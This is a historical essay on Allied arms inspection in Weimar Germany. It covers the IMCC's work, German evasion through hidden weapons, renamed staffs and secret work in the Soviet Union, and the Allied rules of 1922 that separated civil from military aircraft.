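Tanner counts 33,381 control visits by the IMCC in 39½ months of actual inspection, or about 28 a day. His total of about 400 Allied officers for the army, navy and air inspections together seems too low. Burns and Urquidi report 337 officers in the IMCC alone, with about 700 enlisted men, and another 236 officers in the naval commission in August 1921.

Morgan considered the staff far too small, and Burns and Urquidi agree. Even if inspectors had visited only the 7,000 munitions factories, they would have averaged fewer than five visits to each. They also had to inspect barracks, depots, police stations and fortresses.

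### Bad faith or inability

Since the IMCC could not impose penalties, enforcement depended on agreement between the Allied governments. They disagreed from the beginning about why Germany was late in disarming. Part V had set a deadline of 31 March 1920 for reducing the army, but that month a failed right-wing coup led to an uprising in the Ruhr. German troops went in to suppress it, although the treaty barred them from the area. France responded in April by occupying Frankfurt and four other towns. Belgium supported the move, while Britain and Italy dissociated themselves from it.

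Later that month, the Allied leaders met at San Remo in Italy. The Italian premier, Francesco Nitti, said they could either accuse the German government of bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties. He and Lloyd George leaned towards the second view. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, replied that the Germans had constantly lied and cheated, and that another conversation with them would lead to nothing.

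Burns and Urquidi point out that each position implied a different policy. If Germany was trying to comply, the Allies could reasonably give it more time. If it was trying to preserve its military strength, more time would only help it do so, and the Allies had to impose sanctions. The inspectors did not settle the argument, because they disagreed too. Bingham thought that disorder was the main cause of delay and that both the government and the people were eager to disarm. The fortifications subcommission saw passive resistance that gave way gradually under pressure.

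At a conference in Boulogne that June, Foch's committee proposed a statement condemning Germany's "bad faith". Lloyd George had this changed to "lack of goodwill". The Allies refused Germany's request for a permanent army of 200,000, but allowed it 150,000 police.

In July 1920 the Allies met German representatives at Spa, in Belgium, for the first time since the war. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army, offered to reduce it to 100,000 men over fifteen months. Foch's committee wanted this done by 1 September. Lloyd George negotiated a deadline of 1 January 1921 in return for immediate steps to disarm the armed police, the civil guards and the population. The Allies threatened to occupy more territory if Germany failed to meet the terms.

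By the end of December, Foch's committee reported that the German army was down to 100,000 men. But Germany still had not met many of its other obligations, and it was also behind on reparations, its payments for war damage. In the London ultimatum of 5 May 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr. Germany accepted their demands, and by August the committee reported that Germany had destroyed the designated arms, abolished conscription and closed or converted its military schools.

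Tanner gives the ultimatum much of the credit. It probably did speed up disarmament, although the surrender of weapons was already well under way and the army had reached its limit months before. The threat was less effective where compliance was harder to measure. Factory conversion dragged on, the police kept a military character, and volunteer associations still gave Germany a reserve of men. Regional governments such as Bavaria's were protecting the irregular forces, so the IMCC eventually settled for taking those forces' weapons.

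### The Ruhr and the general inspection

In September 1922 the Allies offered to replace the IMCC with a smaller body once Germany had dealt with five remaining points: the police, factory conversion, surplus weapons, the armistice statistics, and laws on arms exports and conscription. Germany replied that any further supervision belonged to the League of Nations, whose Council had a lasting right to investigate under Article 213.

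The two sides were still negotiating when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany responded with passive resistance and refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors. The IMCC made only three visits that year, all without them, before the British refused to continue without their colleagues. The Allies had held the occupation of the Ruhr in reserve as their strongest sanction for enforcing disarmament, but France used it to collect reparations, and inspection largely stopped for almost two years.

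Germany allowed two visits in January 1924 on the understanding that they would be the last. But the Allies insisted on a general inspection of the whole country and gave Germany an ultimatum in May. Before it expired, Édouard Herriot became French premier after an election, replacing Raymond Poincaré, who had ordered the Ruhr occupation. Herriot and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, promised that the IMCC would leave once Germany had met the five conditions of 1922. Germany agreed to the inspection on 30 June, the last day of the ultimatum.

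Dodis' *Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control* lists General Camille Walch as president of the IMCC from July 1924. Under him, the commission carried out its general inspection from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925. Inspectors made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks and more than 2,000 in total, with few serious incidents.

Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. This figure calls for caution because he refers first to cases and then to treaty terms, and does not explain what the inspectors counted. Such a percentage also gives a missing document the same weight as a secretly revived General Staff, one of the violations the Allies now alleged. Burns and Urquidi, by contrast, report that Germany had not corrected most of the faults listed in 1922 and that the inspectors found many new ones.

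### Cologne and Locarno

The inspection had immediate consequences because Allied troops were due to leave the northern zone of the occupied Rhineland, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925. On 5 January, the Allies announced that they would stay, listing six broad violations without details. Germany complained, fairly, that it could not answer unspecified charges. Britain and France then took five months to agree on a detailed list. Britain was willing to leave once Germany had made sufficient progress, while France wanted every term carried out.

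The list Germany received in June contained thirteen violations, broken down into several dozen specific charges. In its own report, published at the same time, the IMCC accused the Germans of resistance and obstruction. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) mentions charges that the Germans had concealed military training for young people and kept secret stocks of arms.

Staying in Cologne was easier for the Allies than occupying new territory, because their troops were already there and Britain supported the decision. It also gave Germany a clear reason to cooperate. That summer, France withdrew from the Ruhr and Germany appointed a general to work with the IMCC. In October, at Locarno, Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders, and Britain and Italy agreed to guarantee them.

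On 23 October, Germany sent the Allies lists of the demands it had met, those it expected to meet, and those that presented "special difficulties". Foch's committee acknowledged "genuine efforts" and saw only three major problems left: the General Staff, the strength of the police, and secret military associations. In mid-November the ambassadors decided to evacuate the Cologne zone even if these remained unresolved. Diplomatic relations and compliance improved at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the progress was due to the Allies' delay in leaving.

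The last troops left the northern zone on 31 January 1926. Tanner mistakenly gives this date for the end of the whole Rhineland occupation, which lasted until June 1930.

### Withdrawal

The IMCC remained in Germany for another year but had less and less to do. Time's *Momentous Transition* describes some 200 Allied officers living well at German expense, each with a car and a German chauffeur. Germany made little progress on the remaining points, and the inspectors discovered that it was modernising fortresses on its eastern border. Germany joined the League in September 1926. Britain was impatient to end the inspections and proposed a minimum list of conditions in November.

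France had been trying to secure permanent inspection of the Rhineland through the League, but its foreign minister, Aristide Briand, gave up this demand. In December 1926 the governments agreed that the IMCC would leave on 31 January 1927. Days before the agreement, a British newspaper had exposed secret German arms work in the Soviet Union, but the Allies took no action.

Morgan later described the withdrawal as a concession made in exchange for Locarno. Tanner argues that coercive disarmament worked while the Allies were united and willing to threaten Germany, and became less effective as they grew more hesitant. The Allied leaders' divergent priorities are also a central theme of Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006). The order of events fits Tanner's argument, since the large-scale destruction of arms came mostly before 1923 and the Allies' failure to act on known violations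 came mostly afterwards.

Burns and Urquidi provide the best evidence that the main weakness was political. They compared the Allied reports with German documents captured in the Second World War and concluded that the IMCC had missed many details but no important evasion, though they admit that violators may not have written everything down. They also found that military attachés and intelligence services detected violations about as well after 1927 as the inspectors had before. This suggests that access to any point in Germany was less essential than it seemed, although the intelligence services could build on seven years of inspection.

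A dispute over new works at Germany's eastern fortresses outlasted the IMCC. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of them, Germany offered to demolish 20, and they settled on 28. Germany would not let a commission return to check, but it accepted visits by individual technical experts from the Allied countries, who confirmed by mid-1927 that it had demolished the 28 works. Supervision then passed to the League under Article 213, but the League never inspected Germany, and no government asked it to.

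## Evasion: what Germany kept, hid and moved abroad

Evasion is an attempt to keep or build a capability that a treaty is meant to remove, while avoiding the penalties for an open breach. It can be plainly illegal, such as hiding rifles, or it can respect the wording of a treaty but defeat its purpose. German soldiers, officials and companies did both in the 1920s. They hid weapons, renamed forbidden organisations, designed ships and guns around the wording of the limits, moved work to other countries, and delayed. They also preserved skills that a larger army would need, and much of this was legal.

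### Hidden weapons

Tanner reports that the Allies discovered 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns at one plant in Saxony. The barrels were behind secret walls, according to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, which adds that Germans also shuffled arms between depots. Versailles allowed the German army only 84 howitzers of that calibre, so the plant held enough barrels to equip it seven times over, though each barrel also needed a carriage, a breech and sights to be usable.

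The best count of what the inspectors missed comes from the German army. On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the IMCC left, the army's commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet that the army was hiding about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers, and 675 light and heavy guns, according to Burns and Urquidi. These totals equal about 8 per cent of the rifles and 14 per cent of the machine guns that Germany had surrendered by July 1922, but only 2 per cent of the light and heavy guns. Inspectors had evidently been better at finding large weapons than small ones, although Heye's figures may include weapons that Germany made or imported after the war.

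Heye was complaining that the hidden ammunition would last for a single day of battle and that the army had no tanks or gas weapons. The navy had kept 3,675 sea mines, although Allied inspectors had allowed it 1,065. It had also scrapped only ten of the 99 guns taken from its surplus warships and stored the rest.

### A staff and a reserve under other names

Article 160 of the treaty dissolved the Great General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and "all similar organisations". General von Seeckt spread its work across the army command and the defence ministry. Much of it went to a new Troops Office (*Truppenamt*), whose four sections dealt with operations, organisation, intelligence and training.

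The inspectors recognised the revived staff in 1923–24. Harold Gordon, a historian quoted by Burns and Urquidi, considered the Troops Office legal and necessary. An army does need somebody to plan its operations, but his view that the office was legal is hard to reconcile with the ban on similar organisations. German officials were careless about the disguise. In January 1930 the head of the British army, General George Milne, reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a "Generalstab" (general staff) with a chief and four sections. The official army list left it out.

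The treaty required soldiers to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by passing large numbers of men through the army. At first the army took volunteers for six months to a year. The IMCC put a stop to this in 1925, but Milne found that short service was returning in other forms. Some 12-year recruits left after about three years, others signed up for only three, and members of patriotic associations joined regular units for short periods of training. The British military attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men received illegal training in 1929. At that rate, the army would have needed about 14 years to train another 100,000.

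Irregular forces were much larger but less useful. The "Black Reichswehr", which the army passed off as labour troops, had somewhere between 20,000 and 80,000 men. The authorities disbanded it in autumn 1923, after one of its leaders, Major Buchrucker, tried to use it for a coup. A border guard in the east eventually had about 45,000 men, many of them from the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' association. Milne thought all the political associations together could supply two million partly trained men, but the associations had few heavy weapons and many were hostile to one another.

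### Designing to the letter

Article 190 let Germany replace its old battleships with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, but it set no limit on the size of their guns. The navy laid down the first of three such ships in 1928. Welding the hull saved weight for armament, and diesel engines gave the ship a very long range. It carried six 11-inch guns, whereas the main naval powers had agreed at Washington in 1922 to limit their own 10,000-ton cruisers to 8-inch guns. Those cruisers could not easily fight the German ship, but they could escape from it because they could make more than 32 knots to its 26.

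Koch, Scheber and Guthe write in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) that the ships exceeded the tonnage permitted by the Versailles treaty, and naval historians generally agree that the finished ships were over the limit. They therefore breached the treaty, although they are the best-known example of designing to its letter. Burns and Urquidi, by contrast, describe the navy as working within the treaty's limits. The new design worried Britain, but according to Tanner, Britain did nothing to stop it.

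The army and navy also built weapons with the forbidden part missing. In a report on 1931, the British attaché, Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, described dummy anti-tank guns that the army was introducing. Only the barrel and part of the mounting were wood; the shield, sights and aiming gear were steel. If the army had real barrels in store, it could make the guns usable in a few hours. In 1932 the naval commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, had new motor boats built with torpedo tubes, then had the tubes removed and kept ready for refitting.

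The treaty let Germany keep its eastern fortresses "in their existing state". German officials read this clause just as inventively, arguing that it meant the existing state of effectiveness, which Germany could preserve only by modernising the fortresses as attackers' weapons improved.

### Work abroad

Versailles banned most arms production in Germany and all trade in war material, but it did not explicitly forbid German companies from designing or making weapons abroad. Burns and Urquidi therefore think such work may have been legal even when the German military subsidised it. The argument is weaker where German officers took part or where the products came back to Germany.

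Submarines are the clearest example. Article 191 forbade Germany to build or acquire any. In 1920 the naval inspectors found a German company making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. German officials refused to show them the drawings or stop the work. In 1922 Krupp's submarine designers set up in the Netherlands behind a Dutch front company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with money from the German navy. A 750-ton boat built at Cadiz in Spain became the model for Germany's later U-25 and U-26. Finnish yards built 250-ton boats from drawings made in the Netherlands, which became the prototypes for U-1 to U-24. Koch and colleagues add that Germans took some of the foreign boats through sea trials, so crews as well as designers gained practice.

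Tanks were harder to develop unnoticed, because testing them meant driving them across country and firing their guns. In 1928 the army paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to design and build two light tanks each, which the companies called tractors. Later the army ordered a heavier model with a 75 mm gun. It did its testing and training at a school in Kazan, on the Volga, which it ran jointly with the Soviet army. Tanner dates the arrangements for Kazan to before the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored relations between Germany and the Soviet Union in April 1922. Koch and colleagues date the school to the late 1920s, which fits the date of the tank contracts better.

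The two armies cooperated because the Soviet Union wanted German technology and the Germans wanted somewhere to use forbidden weapons out of the inspectors' sight. A special group within the Troops Office managed the work, which also included running a flying school at Lipetsk and producing artillery shells to ship to Germany.

Work on gas weapons went badly. A joint factory at Trotsk, near Samara, was supposed to make chlorine and phosgene, but it closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were withholding information. The army later tested gas at Tomka, in the Saratov region, presumably the experiments "at Saratov" that Tanner mentions. In Germany, large chemical companies such as I.G. Farben refused to help, apparently because they feared for their international business. In 1931 officials in the Troops Office were still asking whether the gas programme was worth continuing.

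### Delay and the preservation of skill

According to Tanner, the German government calculated that if it worked slowly, the Allies would eventually soften the terms. This was hard to prove in the early 1920s, when disorder could also explain the delays. That excuse was much weaker by 1930, when the Allied military committee was still complaining about some 1,600 police barracks, ranges and other sites that Germany had agreed in December 1926 to dispose of.

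The treaty helped Germany to preserve military skill. The long terms of service kept the reserve small but produced very experienced soldiers, whom Seeckt trained to lead a larger army. Some writers claim that 40,000 of the 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers. In the imperial army of 1914, the proportion was about 6 per cent. In March 1926 the Allied ambassadors limited non-commissioned officers to a quarter of enlisted men. Krupp kept much of its skilled workforce by making products other than arms.

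### What ministers knew

In September 1922 Seeckt wrote that the government's participation in the arrangements with Russia, "and even the official knowledge" of them, must be excluded. The word "official" left room for ministers to know unofficially.

Burns and Urquidi quote a study that found that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of the army's secret work, and that some actively supported it. doc.surf's *German rearmament* reports that Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921–22, knew about the defence ministry's special group for Russia when it was set up. The source is weak, but Wirth did defend the army's policy in parliament in 1926. Koch and colleagues consider the evidence strong that Gustav Stresemann, chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister until 1929, knew about many violations and approved of them. He was negotiating with the Allies for most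 of that time, including at Locarno.

After Heye's report of February 1927, ministers could no longer claim not to know about the hidden weapons. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, a page on a popular history website, states that the cabinet of Hermann Müller, who became chancellor in 1928, approved secret rearmament. Müller was a Social Democrat and had signed the Treaty of Versailles as foreign minister. Ministers may still not have known the details, since the army decided what to tell them and they had reasons not to ask.

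### The disclosures of December 1926

The Allies had suspected military dealings between Germany and Russia for years. In June 1922 a British minister told Parliament that the government had received many reports of German arms going to Russia but no definite proof (Hansard, 1922). On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany", an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt. The article also described an agreement between Junkers and the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories, according to Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an extract from a history by Frank McDonough. Tanner says German Social Democrats had leaked the information.

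On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, repeated the charges in the Reichstag. Press Association's *German Politics* reported from Berlin that members shouted "knave" and "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out. Scheidemann said that secret arming had taken place "on a colossal scale". The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, described his army reforms but would not answer the speech, because it concerned past events that the government had not had time to investigate. Wirth argued that most of the irregularities came from the need to secure the Polish frontier. A Communist speaker denied any dealings between the German army and Russia (Taranaki Daily News' *Crisis in Reichstag*, 1926). The next day the government lost a vote of no confidence and resigned (Hawera Star's *Secret Arming*, 1926).

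The affair helped bring down the German government, but it did not change Allied policy. On 11 December, eight days after Voigt's article and five days before Scheidemann's speech, the Allies had announced that the IMCC would leave, and they kept to that decision. Koch and colleagues point out that the Allies had long known everything in Scheidemann's speech except the cooperation with Russia.

Tanner suggests that the Allies had come to see a German–Soviet alliance as more dangerous than the violations. If so, punishing Germany for working with Moscow might have pushed the two closer together. Reopening the question of disarmament would also have put the recent Locarno settlement at risk.

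The affair in Russia counts against Burns and Urquidi's conclusion that no important evasion escaped the inspectors. That conclusion may be true of weapons and organisations inside Germany, but the inspectors had no access in Russia, and the Allies seem to have had little more than rumours until a newspaper published the details.

Britain did not want to act on what its intelligence services learned after 1927. When France raised new violations at the Conference of Ambassadors, the British representative replied that only the League could now deal with them. Marshall-Cornwall's report gives some idea of how British officers felt by 1932. He listed forbidden weapons, mechanisation and fortifications in detail, then wrote that "petty restrictions" lead to "petty evasions" and that much of what the Germans had done was for self-defence.

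### What the evasion was worth

Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of Germany's trained cadre. Even if Germany had mobilised all its illegally trained men, its forces would have been smaller than the French active army alone and would have lacked heavy weapons. Tanner considers Germany's continued research, design and testing of weapons more serious.

Burns and Urquidi consider the evasion even less important, concluding that it did not significantly increase German strength before 1933 and that the army owed its quality mainly to legal methods such as careful recruitment and good training. The army's own plans support this conclusion. From 1925 it planned to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but its Ordnance Office considered this unrealistic, so it prepared for 16. In 1928 only three unauthorised companies were making arms and ammunition, and planned cartridge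 output was less than half of what 21 divisions would need. In 1931 the army had ten tanks. Milne, who had no reason to play down the danger, wrote in 1930 that the German army was "not a menace to the peace of Europe", though he thought it was laying the foundations for a large expansion.

The British historian John Wheeler-Bennett credited Seeckt with "staggering success" in getting round the treaty, and claimed that German industry began preparing for mass production once the inspectors had left. But Burns and Urquidi found no sign of mass production in the figures for the 1920s. The historian Berenice Carroll, who studied the Ordnance Office's reports, also found no significant increase in the general level of rearmament after 1927.

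Koch and colleagues accept that no single violation under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democratic government until 1933, had a dramatic military effect, but they argue that together the violations laid the foundations for the rearmament of the 1930s. This fits with most of what Burns and Urquidi say, because a country can be unable to fight a war in 1930 and still be able to rearm faster in 1935.

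Evasion saved Germany the most time on submarines. By 1934, according to Koch and colleagues, parts for twelve were stored at Kiel for assembly, and boats built to the same designs had already been to sea. Evasion saved less time on tanks. The first model that Krupp mass-produced was a light vehicle with machine guns, not one of the 1928 prototypes, so Kazan was probably more valuable for the officers it trained. The gas programme contributed little. Tanner therefore seems right to rank design and testing above hidden manpower, but mainly because of the submarines. The trained cadre was valuable too, but most of it was in the legal army, so stricter inspection would not have removed it.

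### After 1933

Hitler's government inherited these preparations and also kept its rearmament secret for two years. Rearmament began slowly. Before Hitler took office, the army had planned to add about 20 men to each infantry company from April 1933, bringing its strength to roughly 102,500. Hitler decided to treble the army to 300,000 men only after leaving the disarmament conference that October. Estimates of its size in the autumn of 1934 range from 240,000 to 290,000. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brueckeberg October 1 1935*, Krupp delivered five tanks in August 1933 and another 100 in 1934, and disguised their mass production as tractor production. The navy's 1934 budget included two 26,000-ton battleships, each more than twice the Versailles limit.

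Hitler had a diplomatic reason for secrecy. Until Germany recovered the Saar on 1 March 1935, after a vote by its inhabitants, he feared that an open breach might lead France to seize the territory. Within weeks he announced an air force and conscription, and from then on he tried to make German forces look stronger than they were. In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that legalised its new submarines and battleships.

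France had tried to act earlier, sending London a dossier on German rearmament in August 1933. The British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of the evidence, but for months the Foreign Office would not reply. The foreign secretary, John Simon, said that examining the dossier might complicate the disarmament talks, and later that Britain could not reveal the secret sources of its own information. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that there would be "a direct conflict between our two countries" if France took the matter to the League, and France apparently gave up the idea.

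French intelligence estimated the size of Germany's regular army well, putting it at 140,000 men in October 1933. But many French assessments also counted the Nazi party's paramilitary groups as trained troops, and in February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained soldiers. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realise how much stronger their own army still was.

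## Telling civil from military: limits on German aircraft, 1919–1926

Inspectors of the German army decided case by case whether a lorry or a field kitchen counted as war material, but the Allies eventually defined military aircraft by measurable traits such as speed and altitude. An aircraft that exceeded any limit counted as military, even if it had only carried passengers and mail. The Allies took more than two years to produce this definition and kept it in force for four.

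### The air clauses

Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles banned German army and navy air forces. Article 199 gave Germany two months to demobilise their personnel, and Article 200 let Allied aircraft fly over Germany and land there until all Allied troops had left. Article 202 gave Germany three months to hand over its military aircraft, engines and parts. Article 201 banned anyone in Germany from making or importing aircraft, aircraft engines or parts for them, whether civil or military, for six months after the treaty came into force on 10 January 1920.

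Another part of the treaty gave Allied aircraft equal access to German airfields until 1 January 1923, which assumed that Germany would have civil aviation. But the treaty did not explain how to tell civil aircraft from military ones.

That task fell to the Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control, under a British officer, Air Commodore Edward Masterman. It had 257 people in Berlin and another 91 in Stuttgart, Munich and Dresden, according to *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (2019), the aviation historian Ernst Vocke's history of Germany's civil aircraft registers. Its members could inspect aircraft and engine factories, visit every airfield, and decide whether Germans could move aeronautical material.

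### Sorting aircraft one by one

In early 1920 nearly all of Germany's civil aircraft were converted warplanes. The commission held that they belonged to the Allies, including those the German government had already sold to airlines. German officials protested, then proposed cancelling the civil register of about 600 aircraft and opening a new one for aircraft the commission had cleared. The commission agreed and in July 1920 set a limit of 145 former warplanes. Their owners had to buy them a second time, at a price set by the Allies.

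The commission worried about the number of aircraft as well as their types. In autumn 1919 the airline Deutsche Luft-Reederei had 62 aircraft, far more than its few routes seemed to need. Vocke notes that the old engines kept breaking down, which may explain the extra aircraft. But he also reports that the army used the airlines' aircraft for courier and observation flights during unrest, and regularly received lists of their locations. The commission therefore had good reason for suspicion, although a few dozen ageing biplanes would have made a weak air force.

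Some companies cheated by cutting the commission's stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitting them to better aircraft of the same type, putting false numbers on engines, and hiding spare parts behind false walls.

In June 1920 the Allied leaders at Boulogne found that Germany still owed them 1,400 aircraft and 5,000 engines, and that its factories were still building aircraft. The six-month ban on building was due to end on 10 July. As a sanction, the leaders extended it until three months after Germany had complied with Article 202, which left the ban without a fixed end. Germany objected that the treaty did not allow this, but gave way under the London ultimatum of May 1921. It also had to accept in advance whatever definition of a military aircraft the Allies might adopt.

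During the ban, aircraft classified as civil could still be seized. The F 13, an all-metal cabin monoplane made by Hugo Junkers's company at Dessau, first flew in June 1919. The commission classified it as civil on 4 May 1920, but that October it confiscated eleven packed for delivery to the United States.

In *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, a dissertation on Junkers, Byers (2002) argues that the Allies were partly protecting their own manufacturers. He cites a French report of January 1921 that called the F 13 "the craft of the future". An offer Masterman made in August 1920 also supports this view. He proposed letting Junkers export 20 F 13s if each of the five Allied powers received one free, which suggests that he did not consider the aircraft dangerous.

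In February 1922 the commission listed 190 aircraft that German companies had made or started during the ban, about 100 of them Junkers F 13s. Some had been re-registered in the Free City of Danzig, which had no import ban, by adding a small "z" to the German "D" on the fuselage. The manufacturers argued that once the commission had cleared a type as civil, they could keep making it. The Allies eventually settled for a quarter of the aircraft and impounded the rest until the ban ended. Even this was hard to enforce, because many of the F 13s were already abroad.

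### The rules of 1922

On 5 February 1922 the Allies declared that Germany had complied with Article 202, so the ban on building civil aircraft ended on 5 May. In March, France and Britain agreed to define military aircraft by weight, dimensions, speed and engine power, according to the Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922). On 14 April the Allies sent Germany the final rules, which Germans called the *Begriffsbestimmungen*, or definitions.

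Three of the rules concerned the type of aircraft. An aircraft was military if it could fly without a pilot, if it had armour or fittings for weapons, or if it was a single-seater with more than 60 horsepower. The others set limits for all aeroplanes:

- a maximum altitude of 4,000 metres with a full load;
- a speed of 170 km/h at 2,000 metres, with a full load and the engine at full power;
- a useful load of 600 kg, including the crew;
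- a quantity of fuel and oil, in grams per horsepower, of 800 × 170 ÷ V, where V is the aircraft's full-power speed in km/h.

The fuel rule in effect limited range. An aero-engine of the time burned roughly 240 grams of fuel and oil per horsepower per hour at full power, so the permitted fuel would last 800 × 170 ÷ (240 × V) hours. Multiplying this by the speed V gives a range of about 570 km for any aircraft, because faster aircraft were allowed less fuel. A pilot who flew at reduced power could go somewhat further.

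Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from July 1922, also gives airship limits of 30,000 cubic metres for rigid, 25,000 for semi-rigid and 20,000 for non-rigid types. Germany also had to declare its aircraft factories, register all machines, pilots and trainees, and limit its stocks of engines and spare parts to what civil aviation needed. These rules mattered because performance limits do not restrict the number of aircraft. The French air minister, Laurent-Eynac, believed that Germany could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aeroplanes.

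### An airliner measured against the rules

The Staaken E 4/20 was an all-metal airliner designed by Adolf Rohrbach and completed in September 1920. Its four Maybach engines produced about 1,000 horsepower in total. Vocke gives its capacity as 12 to 18 passengers and its top speed as more than 200 km/h, and published specifications usually list a range of about 1,200 km.

| Trait | Limit | Staaken E 4/20 | Result |
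|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 60 horsepower, for single-seaters only | About 1,000 horsepower, many seats | Limit did not apply |
| Speed | 170 km/h | More than 200 km/h | Military |
| Useful load | 600 kg with crew | At least 900 kg for 12 passengers at 75 kg each | Military |
| Fuel | Enough for about 570 km at full power | Range of about 1,200 km | Almost certainly military |
| Altitude | 4,000 m | Reliable figure lacking | Uncertain |

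An aircraft counted as military if it exceeded any one limit, and the E 4/20 exceeded at least two. The Allies had the only one in existence scrapped in November 1922, although the rules did not exist when Rohrbach designed it. According to Vocke, the Allies objected above all to its speed, because the best fighters of 1920 were hardly faster. The classification had some basis, since an aircraft that could carry 18 people for 1,200 km could also have carried a heavy load of bombs, but the E 4/20 had no bomb racks or guns.

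The rules also applied to aircraft with little military value. In the same month, the Allies ordered the destruction of six wartime Rumpler biplanes that a government mapping office used for aerial photography. The commission had cleared them earlier, and by 1922 they were obsolete as warplanes.

German manufacturers protested that the rules made flying less safe. In Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, Felix Kasinger, the director of their association, argues that an airliner should cruise on two-thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather. Airliners could still do this under the speed limit, because the power needed for level flight rises roughly with the cube of speed. An aircraft that reached 170 km/h at full power could cruise at nearly 150 km/h on two-thirds of it. The speed limit mainly made German airliners slow rather than unsafe, although the altitude limit did reduce their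 ability to climb above bad weather. Kasinger argued more convincingly that there was not yet a sharp distinction between civil and military aircraft.

### Checking designs before construction

When the building ban ended, a smaller Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee replaced the control commission. Group Captain Arthur Burdett of Britain's Royal Air Force headed the committee. France and Britain had three members each, and the other powers had two.

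The new committee reviewed aircraft designs, unlike the inspectors who supervised the destruction of rifles. A manufacturer had to submit a description of an aircraft before starting to build it. The committee compared the design with the limits, published the approved types, and visited factories to check. A company could therefore find out whether a design was legal before spending much money on it. Companies responded by submitting several versions of a project so that they could choose between them later, and they never built many of them.

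The factory visits gave the committee a good view of new German designs. Vocke is surprised that the Allies made so little use of what they learned, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they mainly wanted German technology.

The German army also took an interest in the rules. Veiel (1922), in *Vertrauliche Niederschrift von Veiel über die Besprechung mit Major Wilberg*, recorded a confidential discussion of the definitions with a Foreign Office official and Major Helmuth Wilberg, the defence ministry officer in charge of the army's secret air planning.

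### Factories abroad

The rules applied to aircraft in Germany, so the German government gave companies financial incentives to open branches abroad to keep up with technical progress. Dornier went to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark, Heinkel to Sweden, and Albatros to Memel on the Baltic. Heinkel also sold licences to Japan. Laurent-Eynac acknowledged that German construction abroad was "a delicate point".

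Dornier's Wal, a twin-engined flying boat far above the load limit, first flew in Italy in November 1922. Civil airlines and several air forces later used it. Rohrbach set up in Copenhagen, where his company assembled large metal flying boats. Both designers could keep working on the kind of aircraft the Allies had prohibited in Germany, and both sold them openly.

Junkers's factory at Fili, outside Moscow, was part of the German army's secret work with the Soviet Union and had a military purpose from the start. Byers shows that Junkers himself had a different aim from either government. He had lost the American market and hoped to finance a network of airlines.

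A contract of November 1922 required Junkers to equip the Fili plant to make 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year by March 1924. The Soviet government guaranteed to buy only a fifth of the output. It ordered 100 two-seat military aircraft in December 1922, but by the end of 1924 it had received only 73, none of which met the agreed performance. Inflation had destroyed much of the value of the German army's subsidy, and the French occupation of the Ruhr had cut off Junkers's supply of aluminium alloy.

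In 1923 the German army wanted 100 fighters in case the French advanced further into Germany. The director at Fili said the factory was not ready, so the army bought from the Dutch manufacturer Anthony Fokker instead. The Soviet Union bought Fili in 1926 for six million marks and made it the core of its aircraft industry. Andrei Tupolev and other Soviet designers learned metal construction there. An Allied restriction on German aircraft thus helped the Soviet Union build an aircraft industry, while the German army gained very little.

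### Pilots and gliders

Fokker's fighters went to Lipetsk, a town about 400 km south-east of Moscow, where the German army ran a secret flying school from 1925 to 1933. Airlines could keep pilots in practice but could not teach them air combat. Historians usually estimate that the school trained about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers, which was too few to man a larger force but enough to provide its instructors. German airmen also tested new military aircraft there.

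In Germany, the army trained pilots under the cover of sport. ADL (2023), a study by a German association of aviation historians, describes the company Sportflug and lists schools that opened in 1925 at Böblingen, Warnemünde, Staaken and Königsberg. An aircraft for teaching beginners could meet every limit in the rules, because the limits covered its performance, not who was learning to fly it.

Gliders had no engines, so the limits on power, fuel and level speed did not restrict them. Enthusiasts held the first gliding competition in 1920 on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in central Germany, where two years later a glider designed by students in Hanover stayed in the air for more than three hours. The popular history site Weapons and Warfare reports that one air-sports association, which began in 1920, had grown to 50,000 members by 1929. This figure may be unreliable, and most members cannot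 have been pilots, but gliding gave many young Germans their first experience of flying. It was also a genuine sport, so it is misleading to treat all the clubs as a disguised air force.

### Bargaining over the sky

Germany lies across the direct routes from Paris and London to Prague, Warsaw and Moscow. After its duty to admit Allied aircraft expired in January 1923, it could block those routes. According to Byers, the German government also announced that it would apply the Allies' 1922 limits on German aircraft to foreign ones, treating any that exceeded them as military and confiscating them if they landed in Germany.

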